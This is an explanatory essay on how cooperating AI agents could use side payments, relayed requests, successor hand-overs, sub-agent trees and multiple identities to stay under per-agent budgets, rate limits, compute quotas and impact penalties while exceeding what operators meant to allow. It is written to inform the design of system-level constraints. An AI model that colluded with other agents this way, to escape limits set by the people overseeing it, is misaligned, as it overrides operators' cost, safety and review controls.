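# Side payments among cooperating AI agents as a way around per-agent limits

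## Per-agent limits and side payments: the basic terms

A per-agent limit is a cap or penalty computed only from one AI agent's own use or effects. Operators set such limits to contain costs, share scarce machinery and keep any single agent from doing much damage. A side payment is anything of value that one agent gives another, outside the rules their operator set, in return for an action. Agents that can pay one another may each stay within their limits and still, as a group, cause what the limits were meant to prevent. Few experiments test this directly on AI agents, so most conclusions about it rest on theory, inference or the conduct of people and firms.

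### AI agents and their principals

The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), defines an AI agent as software that uses a large language model to plan and carry out its own actions towards goals that people specify. Unlike a simple chatbot, which answers a question and stops, an agent might search the web, run code, read the result, change its plan and carry on, with nobody approving each step. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) uses a broader definition, counting any component that takes a prompt and returns a response as an agent, but notes that other authors also require tools, planning or some control over the order of steps. Payment between agents makes sense mainly under the stricter definitions, since a component with no tools and no choices has little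 to offer.

Operators run many agents at once because large tasks break into parts that agents can work on at the same time. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) write in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that the usefulness of advanced agents depends on how well they split up a complex objective and hand out the pieces. Often an orchestrator agent assigns work to sub-agents; in other cases agents deal with one another as peers. Once an organisation has one agent, "there is little barrier to having many", according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. Casper and Mindermann (2026) report in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that deployment rose sharply in 2025 and kept its momentum into 2026. They also warn that some failures come from the way agents interact, and that safeguards designed for single agents cannot fully cover these failures.

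The principal is the person or organisation that sets the agents' tasks and limits. Economists use the word for someone who delegates a task, and speak of a principal-agent problem when the person who takes it on has different motives. Tomašev and colleagues think most current AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda of their own, but point out an agent can still pursue a badly specified objective in ways its designers never wanted. So agents do not need selfish aims to trade. An agent that is short of tokens has a reason to look for more because it cannot otherwise finish the job.

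### Four kinds of limit

A spending or token budget caps the total that an agent may consume. Tokens are pieces of text, often parts of words, that providers count to measure and bill the use of language models. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) gives each agent a separate budget for each resource, for example 100,000 tokens, 50 calls to outside software and 5 dollars, and ends the run when the agent exhausts any one of them. To show why budgets are needed, Ye and Tan describe a case from late 2025 in which an engineering team ran four research agents with no budget and no live monitoring of costs. Two of the agents got stuck in a loop of clarification requests for eleven days before anyone noticed, and the bill came to 47,000 dollars.

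Language models often overrun a tight budget when it is only written into their instructions, so operators enforce it in the surrounding software. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (2026) describes a component that checks the remaining budget before each call to the model and then records how much the call used.

A rate limit caps how many requests an agent may make in a given period. On its page *Rate limits*, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives the example of 60 requests a minute, which its system may enforce as one request a second. Anthropic uses a token bucket, in which the tokens are permits to make requests, not units of text. The bucket holds a fixed number of permits. Each request removes one, and new permits arrive at a steady rate until the bucket is full. An agent with a bucket of 60 and one new permit a second can make at most 60 + t requests in any period of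 t seconds. After a minute without requests, it can send 60 at once, and then it must slow to one a second.

A compute quota caps the processor time, memory or number of chips an agent can use. Ye and Tan include compute time, in seconds, among the resources that an agent's contract can limit. Suppose an agent may run its own programs for one hour on one graphics processor. After that hour, it cannot run another simulation, even if it has most of its tokens left.

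An impact penalty works differently from these caps. It is a deduction from an agent's reward that grows with how much the agent changes the world, or its own power over the world. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward at each step as

r(s_t, a_t) − β · d(s_{t+1}; s′_{t+1})

The first term is the ordinary reward for taking action a_t in state s_t. The second is a penalty, weighted by β, for the distance d between the resulting state s_{t+1} and a baseline state s′_{t+1}. The baseline can be the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing at that step, so that the penalty reflects the agent's own effects.

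In their example, an agent has to cross a room quickly, and a vase stands on the shortest path. The agent walks around the vase because the penalty for breaking it outweighs the little time saved. An agent told to make an omelette still breaks the eggs, because the reward for the omelette is larger than the penalty.

Attainable utility preservation, a method which *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) presents, aims the penalty at power. It asks how well the agent could pursue various other goals if it turned to them, and charges the agent for changing the answer. With N such goals, and V_g(s) for the most that the agent could achieve of goal g starting from state s, one version of the distance is

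d(s; s′) = (1/N) · Σ_g |V_g(s′) − V_g(s)|

Because the formula takes absolute values, it penalises a gain in ability as much as an equal loss. Randomly generated goals also produced cautious and effective behaviour, so the goals need not be well chosen. This evidence and that of Krakovna and colleagues come from gridworlds, which are small simulated floor plans, whereas budgets and rate limits are everyday tools. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on attainable utility preservation with a method that adjusts the weight of the penalty while the agent runs.

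Ye and Tan compared eight major toolkits for building agents and found that all of them could cap the number of steps and the running time, and offered at least partial token limits. None had a built-in rule to keep the combined budgets of sub-agents within the budget they were drawn from.

### Side payments and side contracts

Money is only one of the things with which agents can pay.

| What one agent gives | Example |
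|---|---|
| Money | It pays the other agent's fee for a database |
| Unused quota | It lets the other agent send requests through its account |
| Work | It runs a search and hands over the results |
| Access | It copies out a file that the other agent cannot open |
| Information | It passes on a list of leads that have already failed |
| Risk | It takes the step that might bring a penalty or a shutdown |
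| A promise | It undertakes to help with a later task |

The part of a limit that an agent leaves unused, the second item in the table, is its slack.

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes several hypothetical exchanges of this kind. One robot pays another for the time and energy it spends on a nearby errand. A third agent, which has no body but knows where the robots are, sells a summary that helps the second robot judge whether the price is fair. In another scenario, two personal assistants want the same holiday accommodation for their users. One gives way in return for a virtual currency, which it can spend on a request that matters more to its user. The currency might also be exchangeable for ordinary money, and so for a budget of computing power. These scenarios assume open markets that people design and supervise. The same transfers count as side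 payments when they happen outside the operator's rules.

A side contract is the agreement behind a side payment. It sets out who does what and who pays, and the operator either does not know of it or made no provision for it. *Data-Driven Contract Design for Multi-Agent Systems with Collusion Detection* (2021) models collusion between two agents whom a principal pays according to their output. If one agent is more productive, it does all the work, at the level it would choose if it were the principal's only supplier. The other does nothing and receives a fraction α of the first agent's expected pay. The fraction must be large enough for the idle agent to accept and small enough for the working agent to gain. If no α meets both conditions, there is no bargain. Two equally productive agents split the work with no side payment. The model assumes this division of labour and does not draw it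 from observations of agents.

Theories of such bargains often assume transferable utility, which means that one agent can give part of its gain to another without loss, in something both value equally, such as a common currency. A group can then choose the plan with the largest total gain and use payments to divide that gain among its members.

### Delegation, trade and collusion

Suppose agent A has tokens to spare and uses 20,000 of them on a search that agent B needed. Whether anything was wrong depends on what the principal had allowed and why the principal set the limit, so a log of the transfer would not be enough to tell.

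The search may be plain delegation. Tomašev and colleagues use that word to include assigning authority and responsibility as well as splitting up a task, so that someone is accountable for the outcome. A principal who permits delegation can attach terms to it. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) describes how software can check an agent's authority. Under its scheme, an agent can pass part of its authority to another, and the grant can be restricted so that it expires at a set time, applies only under stated conditions, or can be passed on only a fixed number of times. Some operators already set such limits. According to Casper and Mindermann, Anthropic's service for running managed agents restricts how deep delegation can go and how many agents can run at once in a session.

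The principal may also never have considered that agents might trade. For example, A and B might swap work so that each finishes sooner, with no rule about such swaps. The swap involves a side payment if B gives something in return, but the principal might be pleased to learn of it.

Collusion is cooperation between agents that serves them or their tasks against the principal's rules or purposes. Definitions differ on what else they require. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) uses the term for unwanted cooperation between AI systems, and notes that collusion in the ordinary sense is generally secretive and comes at someone else's expense. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) reviews a definition by Foxabbott and colleagues, who drop the requirements of secrecy and intention on the grounds that the harm is the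 same without them and that an artificial system may have no intentions. The broader definition is more useful for limits on agents, because an operator whose safeguard has failed is no better off if the agents acted openly or meant no harm.

Agents can also collude without making payments or even talking to each other. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the full study behind the Australian department's summary, distinguishes explicit collusion, in which agents discuss a joint strategy, from tacit collusion, in which each adapts to what it sees the others do. It adds a steganographic form, in which agents hide signals in their choice of words, the size of their bids or the timing of their actions. Side contracts are mostly explicit or steganographic, because the parties have to agree on who owes what.

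Pooling is often useful, and some providers build it in. Anthropic lets a customer divide its allowance among workspaces, separate compartments of one account. In the company's example, an organisation with 40,000 input tokens a minute limits one workspace to 30,000. Other workspaces can use the remaining 10,000 and whatever that workspace leaves unused. The organisation's overall cap always applies, even if the workspace limits add up to more. This kind of sharing wastes less capacity without undermining any of the provider's aims.

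So pooling is a fault only when it defeats the limit's purpose. If the principal capped A and B separately just to divide a fixed bill, it may not matter which of them pays for the search. But if the cap was meant to keep B from taking a line of work past a certain point before a person reviewed it, A's help removes that safeguard, even though both agents stayed within budget.

### Notation and a running example

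Each agent i, from 1 to n, uses an amount x_i of some resource and has a cap b_i. A per-agent limit is the condition x_i ≤ b_i, which the operator checks for each agent separately. Ye and Tan write their budgets in much the same way. If an agent has several budgets, each resource has its own x_i and b_i. An impact penalty sets no b_i in advance, but it implies a rough one, the level beyond which further impact adds more to the agent's penalty than to its earnings.

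The meter records x_i against the agent that spends it, whoever benefits. In the search example, the 20,000 tokens count towards A's total, not B's.

What the principal cares about is some function of everyone's use together, H(x_1, …, x_n), with larger values being worse. H might be the total bill, the number of requests that reach one website in the same second, or the combined effort that several agents put behind a single aim. Let h be the largest value that the principal meant to allow. The agents get round the limit when

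x_i ≤ b_i for every i, and yet H(x_1, …, x_n) > h.

A system-level constraint, by contrast, is a cap, price or prohibition computed from what the whole group does.

Suppose a company assigns ten research agents to review the published evidence on a question. Each agent has 100,000 tokens, 20 dollars to spend on paid sources, and a rate limit of one request per second with a burst of 60 (a bucket that holds 60 permits). The company based these limits on what one agent would reasonably need, and no agent's limits depend on what the other nine do. The agents share a message channel for passing on findings, but they can also use it to make other arrangements.

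## What trade does to budgets, rate limits and compute quotas

### The total never exceeds the sum of the caps

Trade among a fixed set of agents cannot push their total use above the sum of their caps. If x_i ≤ b_i for every agent i, adding the n inequalities gives

x_1 + … + x_n ≤ b_1 + … + b_n

The limit on the total holds whatever bargains and payments the agents make. It holds even if they trade the caps themselves, so that agent i ends up with a cap of b_i + q_i. Every unit that one agent gains is a unit that another gives up, so the q_i add up to zero and the sum of the caps stays the same. The ten research agents can therefore never use more than 1,000,000 tokens or spend more than 200 dollars between them, and the same holds for any other resource with its own cap. If the harm depends only on the total, as a bill does, an operator who could accept every agent using its whole cap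 does not need to worry about trade.

Governments rely on this arithmetic when they let firms trade permits to pollute, because the permits add up to the total the government chose, whoever ends up holding them. *The Effect of Allowance Allocations on Cap-and-Trade System Performance* (Hahn and Stavins, 2012) examines the independence property, the claim that under suitable conditions trade leads to the same cheapest final allocation no matter who held the permits at first. Writing on VoxEU, an economics site, Hahn and Stavins connect this property to Ronald Coase's 1960 argument that the initial distribution of property rights need not matter for efficiency. Market power and transaction costs can break the property, and they find support for it in some real schemes but not in all. Such failures change who pollutes and at what cost, but total pollution stays under the cap as long as the regulator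 enforces it.

A regulator picks the total first and then divides it up, whereas operators of agents often start with the limit for each agent. In the running example, the company set that limit at 100,000 tokens, based on what one agent would reasonably need, without choosing the resulting total of a million.

### Slack gets used

Suppose the ten agents use an average of 30,000 tokens each, for a total of 300,000. The remaining 700,000 is slack. Once they can trade, an agent that runs short can draw on the others' slack, and the total can rise to 1,000,000 without any agent breaking its cap. The actual increase depends on demand. If the agents that run short want only 50,000 more tokens between them, the total rises to 350,000.

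An operator who plans from past use could badly underestimate total use once agents trade. If ten agents' use varies independently, each around 30,000 tokens with a standard deviation of 20,000, the total has a standard deviation of about 63,000. Without trade, a total of 1,000,000 would be eleven standard deviations above the average, so the operator would never see anything close to it. Trade removes the independence, because one agent's spare tokens go to meet another's shortage.

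There is some evidence that AI agents leave much of their budgets unused. In *Agent in a Bottle*, Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues (2026) gave agents millions of short texts to label or score, with a budget of 5 million tokens and ten hours for each run. Runs with GPT 5.6 Terra cost an average of $8.76 on one task and $1.39 on another, under the same token budget. Some of that gap may come from the different prices of input and output tokens, but a sixfold difference suggests that the model left much of its token budget unused on the cheaper task. The experiment did not include trade, so it did not test whether another agent would have used the remaining tokens.

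The same experiment shows why a cap on tokens only loosely limits output. Agents usually wrote a program or trained a small model, which then processed the whole workload without using any more tokens. Claude Opus 5 sorted 2.62 million pairs of search queries and products this way for about 26 dollars, while asking the model about each pair separately would have cost an estimated 17,273 dollars. The cheaper method scored about 82% of what the model achieved when asked directly. An agent that built such a program could also give copies to nine other agents using very few tokens. The agents' output can therefore grow substantially even when their total metered usage is bounded.

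### Use gathers in one place

Trade also changes where the tokens go. If agents can transfer quota, one agent may spend the whole million tokens, and its own meter will show it. More often, the operator's software fixes each agent's cap, so agents can only transfer work. Each meter then still reads 100,000 or less, even though all the tokens go to a single project.

To see why the meters miss this, let w_ik be the tokens that agent i spends on project k. Each meter adds up one agent's spending over all projects:

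x_i = Σ_k w_ik

The effort behind a project adds up over agents instead:

y_k = Σ_i w_ik

Per-agent limits cap each x_i, but any single y_k can still rise as high as b_1 + … + b_n. If the company assumed that each agent would have its own project, it may have believed that no project could use more than 100,000 tokens. With ten agents working for the same project, that project can use up to 1,000,000.

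When the damage pollution does to health depends on where it is emitted, capping total emissions does not cap the harm, because permits can move to the places where pollution does the most damage. Fowlie and Muller point out in *Market-Based Emissions Regulation* that many American trading schemes charge one permit price for such emissions, wherever the source is. By analogy, a million tokens spread over ten harmless projects may cause less trouble than a million spent on one project that the principal wanted to keep small.

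Handing over work uses tokens, which keeps the practical ceiling below the theoretical one. In Anthropic's toolkit for building agents, an ordinary sub-agent starts with an empty conversation, learns about the task from the text its parent writes, and sends back only its final report. *Token Economics for LLM Agents*, a survey by He, Chen and colleagues (2026), treats the tokens agents use for coordination as a transaction cost, like the time a firm's staff spend in meetings. Suppose agent B uses 1,000 tokens to request a search and 2,000 to read the answer. If the search takes 20,000 tokens of agent A's budget, B saves 17,000. If the question takes only 2,500 tokens to answer, B would do better to work alone.

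### When two agents gain from trade

Agents have a reason to trade when the same tokens are worth more to one than to another. The shadow price of a resource is what one more unit of it is worth to an agent that is short of it. Suppose a thousand more tokens are worth 5 cents to agent B and 1 cent to agent A. If A gives B a thousand tokens for a payment of p cents, then

A gains p − 1, and B gains 5 − p.

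Both agents gain from any payment between 1 and 5 cents. The payment only determines how they split the joint gain, which is always 4 cents. If the transfer itself has a cost, such as for briefing and reading, the trade is still worth making as long as that cost is below 4 cents. An agent that isn't using its full limit has a shadow price of zero, so it loses nothing by accepting even the smallest payment.

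The size of the caps decides how large the gain can be. For a simple model, suppose that each further thousand tokens is worth a little less than the one before. An agent that could use d thousand tokens in all, and has a cap of b thousand, has the shadow price

λ = 0.05 · (d − b), or zero if b is at least d

Suppose A's task needs 120,000 tokens and B's needs 200,000. If each agent is capped at 100,000, their shadow prices are 1 and 5 cents per thousand tokens, as in the example. Each thousand tokens that A passes to B raises A's shadow price by 0.05 cents and lowers B's by the same amount. The gap of 4 cents closes after 40,000 tokens, when both shadow prices are 3 cents. The gap averages 2 cents per thousand tokens over the transfer, so the two agents gain 80 cents in total.

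| Cap on each agent | A's shadow price | B's shadow price | Largest joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 150,000 | 0 | 2.5 | 57.5 |
| 120,000 | 0 | 4 | 80 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 5 | 80 |
| 20,000 | 5 | 9 | 60 |

When caps are generous, the agents gain nothing from trade. As the operator tightens the caps, B runs short of tokens while A still has some to spare, and the gain from trade rises. Once both agents are short, further tightening raises both shadow prices equally in this model, so the gain levels off. When the caps fall below 40,000, the gain shrinks because A runs out of tokens to sell.

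A bad fit between caps and needs has a stronger effect. If the total stays at 200,000 but A gets 120,000 and B gets 80,000, the shadow prices become 0 and 6, the best transfer is 60,000 tokens, and the gain more than doubles, to 180. As long as both agents could use more and A has enough to sell, the gain grows with the square of the gap between the shadow prices. Caps of 60,000 for A and 140,000 for B leave no gain, because they already match the best division. An operator who gives every agent the same cap regardless of task unintentionally creates many gaps between shadow prices.

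Agents can also gain by exchanging one resource for another. For example, A may have spent its 20 dollars on paid articles but have 60,000 tokens left, while B has money but no tokens. Neither can continue alone, but B can buy more articles for A to analyse. The pair then does work that their separate limits had stopped, while still staying within their combined budget for each resource.

These results follow from the model's assumptions, and no experiment on AI agents has tested them directly. He and colleagues describe tokens as a medium of exchange and a unit of account, because providers bill by the token, but they leave dynamic token markets to future research. They also note that tokens differ in how much useful thought they contain, so a thousand tokens from a strong model may trade for several thousand from a weak one.

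### Rate limits

Trade affects rate limits somewhat differently from budgets. For a token bucket with capacity B and refill rate r, the earlier bound of 60 + t requests in t seconds becomes B + r·t. *Token Bucket Rate Limiting*, a chapter of an online networking textbook, proves this by tracking the number of permits in the bucket, plus the requests made so far, minus r·t. This quantity starts at B, when the bucket is full. A request doesn't change it, because each request removes one permit and adds one to the request count. Refilling doesn't change it either, because permits are added at the same rate as r·t grows. When the bucket is full, new permits are lost and the quantity falls. It therefore never exceeds B, and since the bucket can't hold fewer than zero permits, the requests made so far can't exceed B + r·t.

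With B = 60, r = 1 per second and t = 600 seconds, one research agent can make 660 requests in ten minutes. If the other nine send requests on its behalf and pass back the answers, the ten together can make 6,600, including 600 at the first instant. According to the chapter, N flows that each obey a bucket with rate r and capacity B together obey one with rate N·r and capacity N·B, though the traffic needs the full combined capacity only when all N bursts coincide. Bursts from independent senders rarely coincide, but agents that relay for one another can time theirs to do so.

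Here too the total stays within the sum of the caps, because ten agents could always have made 6,600 requests between them. With trade, all of those requests can serve one purpose or reach one website. A site owner who expected one request a second from the agent reading its pages may receive ten.

Agents cannot save much unused rate capacity. An agent that sits idle for an hour receives 3,600 new permits, but its bucket holds only 60. A helper therefore has to relay requests as its permits arrive, whereas unspent tokens stay available until the budget expires. An idle helper gives up nothing by relaying, so it can accept a very low price.

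Under fair queuing, which the chapter also covers, the network divides an idle sender's share among the others. Token buckets do not redistribute that share, and an operator may have chosen them to limit each sender even when there is spare capacity. Agents that relay for each other make separate token buckets work much like fair queuing, even though the operator did not choose that.

Operators sometimes apply two buckets to the same sender, a small one for short peaks and a larger one for the long-run average. Relaying multiplies both limits by ten.

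### Compute quotas

A compute quota can cap several different things, and trade weakens some of these caps more than others.

Processor time works like a token budget. If each of ten agents may use one graphics processor for ten hours, they have a hundred processor-hours between them. Suppose one agent needs thirty hours to train a model. It can save its progress after ten hours and hand the file to a second agent, which can later pass it to a third, so that no agent exceeds its quota.

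A cap on memory is harder to trade around than a cap on time, because agents cannot simply add their allowances together. If a program needs 60 gigabytes at once and each agent may use 40, two agents can run it only if they can split it between two machines. Many programs do not split cleanly, and those that do lose time exchanging data. A memory cap gives less protection against work that agents can cut into pieces.

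If all ten agents have to stop at noon, trade can't give any of them more time. A helper can still lend its processor before noon, so trade may increase the work done by then. Whether a time limit works like a deadline depends on how the software measures it. Docker's *Budget*, which documents a tool for running agents, describes a time limit that counts the time agents spend working but not the time a session sits idle, so agents can divide it among themselves.

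### Successors and sub-agents

The bound on the total depends on the number of agents staying fixed, as it has so far. A new agent with a new budget adds its own b to the right-hand side.

The simplest case is a successor. An agent nears its cap, writes down what it has learned and what remains to be done, and another agent carries on from the notes. If the second agent was already there, with tokens to spare, this is ordinary trade and the total stays within the original sum. But if someone starts the second agent for the purpose, the total rises with each hand-over. A chain of m agents with b tokens each, which lose c tokens at every hand-over to writing and reading notes, can put

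m·b − (m − 1)·c

tokens into the task itself. With b = 100,000, c = 10,000 and ten agents in a row, that comes to 910,000. Every agent obeyed its cap, and a log that lists agents one by one would show ten runs of normal size.

Hand-overs of this kind happen for good reasons, such as resuming a long task on another day. Their effect on a limit depends on whether the count carries over. In Anthropic's toolkit, the spending cap applies to one call to the agent, and when a later call resumes the same session, earlier spending does not count against it. The toolkit also reports the session's total estimated cost, which an operator could use to build a cap on the entire task. Docker applies its budget to the session, so spending accumulates across all of a user's messages, but a new session starts with a fresh budget.

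Calendar periods have a similar effect. A monthly cap of 500 dollars allows 6,000 dollars a year, so a project that can wait can spend more than one that has to finish this month.

Sub-agents make the total grow faster, because they multiply at each level. If every agent may start k others, down to a depth of d levels, and each new agent receives its own budget b, the whole tree can use

b · (1 + k + k² + … + k^d)

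With k = 5 and two levels below the first agent, there are 31 agents, and a limit of 100,000 tokens per agent allows 3.1 million tokens in all. A third level raises the totals to 156 agents and 15.6 million tokens.

Such a tree of sub-agents can form without any scheming. Anthropic notes that Claude decides when to start sub-agents and how many, and that Claude Opus 5 delegates more readily than earlier models. Written instructions can influence this delegation, but the company advises developers to set enforced limits as well. Its toolkit lets them limit the tree's depth, the number of sub-agents running at once, and the cost of the whole tree.

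Developers of agent software disagree about what allowance a new agent should receive. In OpenClaw, a framework for running agents, each nested orchestrator gets its own allowance of simultaneous child runs, and its children do not use the first session's slots. This limits the load from each orchestrator, but the total load also depends on the number of orchestrators. Docker makes agents that name the same budget share it, explaining that a run with separate allowances could spend "max_cost × N simply by fanning out to N sub-agents".

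*Concordat* (2026) describes software that subtracts a child agent's token allowance from its parent agent's, so that agents can't spend the same tokens twice. An early version accepted negative amounts, so a parent with 100,000 tokens could give a child -50,000 and end up with 150,000. This small bookkeeping error undid the guarantee, and the developers fixed it in the next version.

### Multiple identities

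A per-agent limit also depends on the operator being able to tell how many agents there are. If one agent can appear as ten, it gets ten caps. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack, a term from Douceur's 2002 paper on peer-to-peer networks, *The Sybil Attack*. In these networks, machines that do not know one another share storage or computation, and the same task is often given to several machines as a safeguard. The safeguard fails if one machine receives all the copies under different names.

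Douceur asks how a machine could check, using only messages, that two names belong to two different machines. It might give each name a task that one machine could not do for both, such as solving a hard puzzle within a time limit. His first result is that an attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest participant can pass as ρ participants. Any test that the weakest participant can pass needs no more than that participant's resources, and the attacker has enough for ρ such tests. A network that admits small computers therefore can't prevent a large one from posing as many.

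The second result is that the tests must take place simultaneously. If they take place one after another, an attacker can present any number of identities, because the resources it used for the first test are free again for the second. Letting accepted members vouch for newcomers also fails, because a large enough group of false members can vouch for an unlimited number of others. Douceur concludes that, without a central authority to vouch for identities, Sybil attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions about equal resources and coordination.

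The second result closely resembles the chain of successors. In both, something that a participant can use only once at a time becomes available again, and a check that looks at one participant at a time does not detect this. If each identity has a limit of b, an agent that can obtain g identities has a total limit of g·b, and g has no upper bound when the tests are run in sequence.

A company that runs ten agents of its own can act as the central authority that a peer-to-peer network lacks, because it started the agents and can keep a list of them. The Sybil problem matters more to outsiders, such as a website that limits the number of requests per account but cannot tell who is behind each account. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* reports that trusted certification is the only approach that could eliminate such attacks completely, and that it depends on an authority giving each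 participant exactly one identity. With AI agents, it is unclear what counts as a participant. Ten copies of a model are separate running programs that could each honestly pass a test of computing power, yet they may all serve one person. Most limits depend on whom an agent serves, which could be established by a certificate linking each agent to its principal but not by proof that the programs are distinct.

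### How providers and frameworks count use

Most large providers of language models set limits for organisations, projects or workspaces rather than for individual agents. OpenAI applies rate limits to organisations and to projects within them, not to individual users. Google counts requests to its Gemini models per project, so access keys in the same project share a limit. Mistral AI's *Usage limits* describes rate limits and monthly spending caps for each workspace. Anthropic, as the previous section described, sets limits for the organisation and lets customers add lower ones for workspaces.

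Spending caps can be divided more finely. According to OpenAI's *Spend limits*, a customer can set one hard monthly cap for the organisation and others for single projects. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors* also describes a monthly cap for a single access key. If each agent has its own key, that last cap is a true per-agent limit, and the points above about slack and concentration all apply to it.

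The unit varies much more in frameworks, the software that developers use to build and run agents. *Agent libOS* (2026), for instance, presents a system that charges each use to the responsible agent and every agent above it in the chain of delegation.

| Service or software | What its limits count |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, model access | An organisation, with optional lower limits per workspace |
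| OpenAI, model access | An organisation and each project, with optional spending caps per key |
| Google, Gemini models | A project |
| Mistral AI, model access | A workspace |
| Anthropic, agent toolkit | One call, including the cost of all its sub-agents |
| Docker | One session, or a named budget that several agents share |
| OpenClaw | Child runs at one time, for each session that starts them |
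| *Concordat* | Each agent, with a child's share taken out of its parent's |
| *Agent libOS* | Each agent and all the agents above it |

When ten agents share one organisation's account, the provider's cap covers their combined use, so trade among them cannot get round it. But providers set these caps to protect their own capacity and prevent unexpected bills, so the caps can be far too high to usefully limit one research agent. The ten agents are allowed to spend 200 dollars between them, while Anthropic's lowest standard tier allows 500 dollars a month and a higher one allows 200,000. Together they can send 600 requests a minute at their steady rate, while the lowest standard limit Anthropic lists for any model is 1,000. All ten could work for one project and stay well within the provider's limits.

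When an organisation buys from two providers, each applies its own cap, and neither cap limits the organisation's total use across both. *Token Budgets* (2026), which catalogues 63 incidents of agents overrunning their budgets, makes this point about OpenAI's cap on the length of a single response. OpenAI enforces the cap on its own servers, so a customer's software cannot bypass it, but the cap does not distinguish between agents or add up use across providers.

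Meters also differ in what they leave out. Docker's spending cap does not count the use of any model the software has no price for, though it displays a warning. If an agent with a priced model passes work to one with an unpriced model, the recorded total falls while the real cost may not. Anthropic's default limits on input tokens do not count text that a model rereads from a cache, a temporary store of earlier input. A customer with a limit of 2 million input tokens a minute can therefore process 10 million a minute if 80% of them come from the cache.

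The meters also don't stop an agent exactly at its limit. OpenAI warns that spending can go slightly over a hard cap before the whole system registers that the cap has been reached. Docker checks its limits between an agent's turns, so a run can overshoot by the turn in progress. Agents that share a balance can also overshoot it by starting tasks at the same time. If two agents each see the same 10,000 tokens left and both start a task of that size, together they use 20,000. *Agent libOS* avoids this by reserving an operation's maximum possible usage before it starts, then settling the account once the actual usage is known.

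## How several agents can escape a penalty on impact

### The shape of the penalty

Trading budgets and quotas cannot take a fixed set of agents past the sum of their caps, but an impact penalty sets no such limit. A group's total penalty for a given amount of impact depends on how its members divide that impact and how steeply the penalty rises.

Suppose a project has a total impact of 10 units, and the impacts of separate agents add up. If each agent's penalty is the square of its impact, one agent incurs a penalty of 100, while ten agents that cause 1 unit each incur a total of 10. If each agent's penalty is instead the amount by which its impact exceeds 2 units, one agent incurs a penalty of 8, while five agents that cause 2 units each incur none.

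| Penalty on an agent's impact x | One agent | Five equal agents | Ten equal agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared, x² | 100 | 20 | 10 |
| Only the part above 2 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Linear, x | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Square root, √x | 3.2 | 7.1 | 10 |

If the penalty is linear, the agents' total penalty is the same however they split the impact, which matters again in the section on rules for secret side contracts. If the penalty rises more and more slowly as impact grows, as a square root does, the total is lowest when one agent causes all the impact.

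More generally, let P(x) be the penalty on one agent, with P(0) = 0, and let X be the total impact. If P curves upwards, equal shares are cheapest, and n agents pay

n · P(X/n)

As n grows, the total penalty falls towards X · P′(0), where P′(0) is the penalty per unit of impact when impact is close to zero. For the squared penalty, P′(0) is zero, so enough agents can cause any amount of impact with almost no total penalty. An operator can set a lower bound on the total by adding a linear term. With a penalty of x + x² and a total impact of 10, a lone agent incurs 110 and ten agents sharing the impact equally incur 20 between them, but the total never falls below 10, however many agents there are.

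Side payments give other agents a reason to take on a share of the impact. Suppose a project is worth 50 to agent A, but A would face a penalty of 100 for doing it alone, so A leaves it undone. If nine other agents take one unit of impact each, A's penalty drops to 1, and each helper needs at least 1 to cover its own penalty. Any payment between 1 and about 5.4 per helper leaves all ten better off, provided that the agents value payments in the same units as penalties.

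### Impacts that do not add up

Real impacts are rarely additive. If two agents delete the same file, the damage happens once, but each agent may be penalized for it. The reverse case, in which agents that do no harm alone cause side effects together, matters more for safety. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2024) studies this case. In its example, several warehouse robots carry large shelves through a narrow corridor at the same time, and people can no longer get through. A penalty calculated for each robot on its own would be zero for all of them.

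Their remedy starts from a joint penalty R_N(s) for the state s that the robots produce together. Software then divides it according to how much each robot could have reduced it, for instance by carrying a smaller shelf. Leaving out a tiny constant, the blame score of robot i is

b_i = ½ · (R* + R_N(s) − lowest penalty that robot i could have brought about)

where R* is the largest joint penalty possible. Each robot pays the fraction b_i / Σ b_j of the joint penalty. If R* and the present penalty are both 10, and one robot could have cut the penalty to 4 and another only to 8, their scores are 8 and 6, and they pay about 5.7 and 4.3.

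The shares add up to the joint penalty, so rearranging who does what lowers the total only if it clears the corridor. Rustagi and Saisubramanian tested the method in simulation and on mobile robots, and it reduced side effects by changing the behaviour of only some of the robots. The robots were cooperative and made no payments. *Who Bears the Burden?* (2026) also separates the size of the penalty from its division, here among learning agents. The size depends on the group's total cost, and a second set of numbers determines who bears the penalty.

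Most work on impact penalties has dealt with one agent at a time, and the best-known measures depend on what that agent could do.

### Relative reachability and attainable utility

Relative reachability, the measure that Krakovna and colleagues proposed, penalises an agent for closing off possibilities. The reachability of state y from state x is

R(x; y) = max over policies of E[γ^N]

where N is the number of steps the agent needs to get from x to y, E is the average over chance, and γ is a discount factor no greater than 1. With γ = 0.9, a state three steps away has a reachability of 0.73, and a state the agent can never reach has 0. The penalty compares the current state s_t with the baseline state s′_t, averaging over all possible states s:

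d_RR(s_t; s′_t) = (1/|S|) · Σ_s max(R(s′_t; s) − R(s_t; s), 0)

An agent that breaks a vase incurs a penalty because it can no longer reach any state in which the vase is whole. Gaining new possibilities adds no penalty, because the formula replaces negative differences with zero.

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) counts gains as well as losses, and its full formula compares actions instead of states. Let Q_i(s, a) be the most that the agent could achieve of auxiliary goal i after taking action a in state s. Writing ∅ for doing nothing, *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* states the full reward as

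R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Σ_i |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)| / Σ_i Q_i(s, ∅)

The denominator keeps the penalty from depending on the units of the auxiliary goals, and λ sets its weight.

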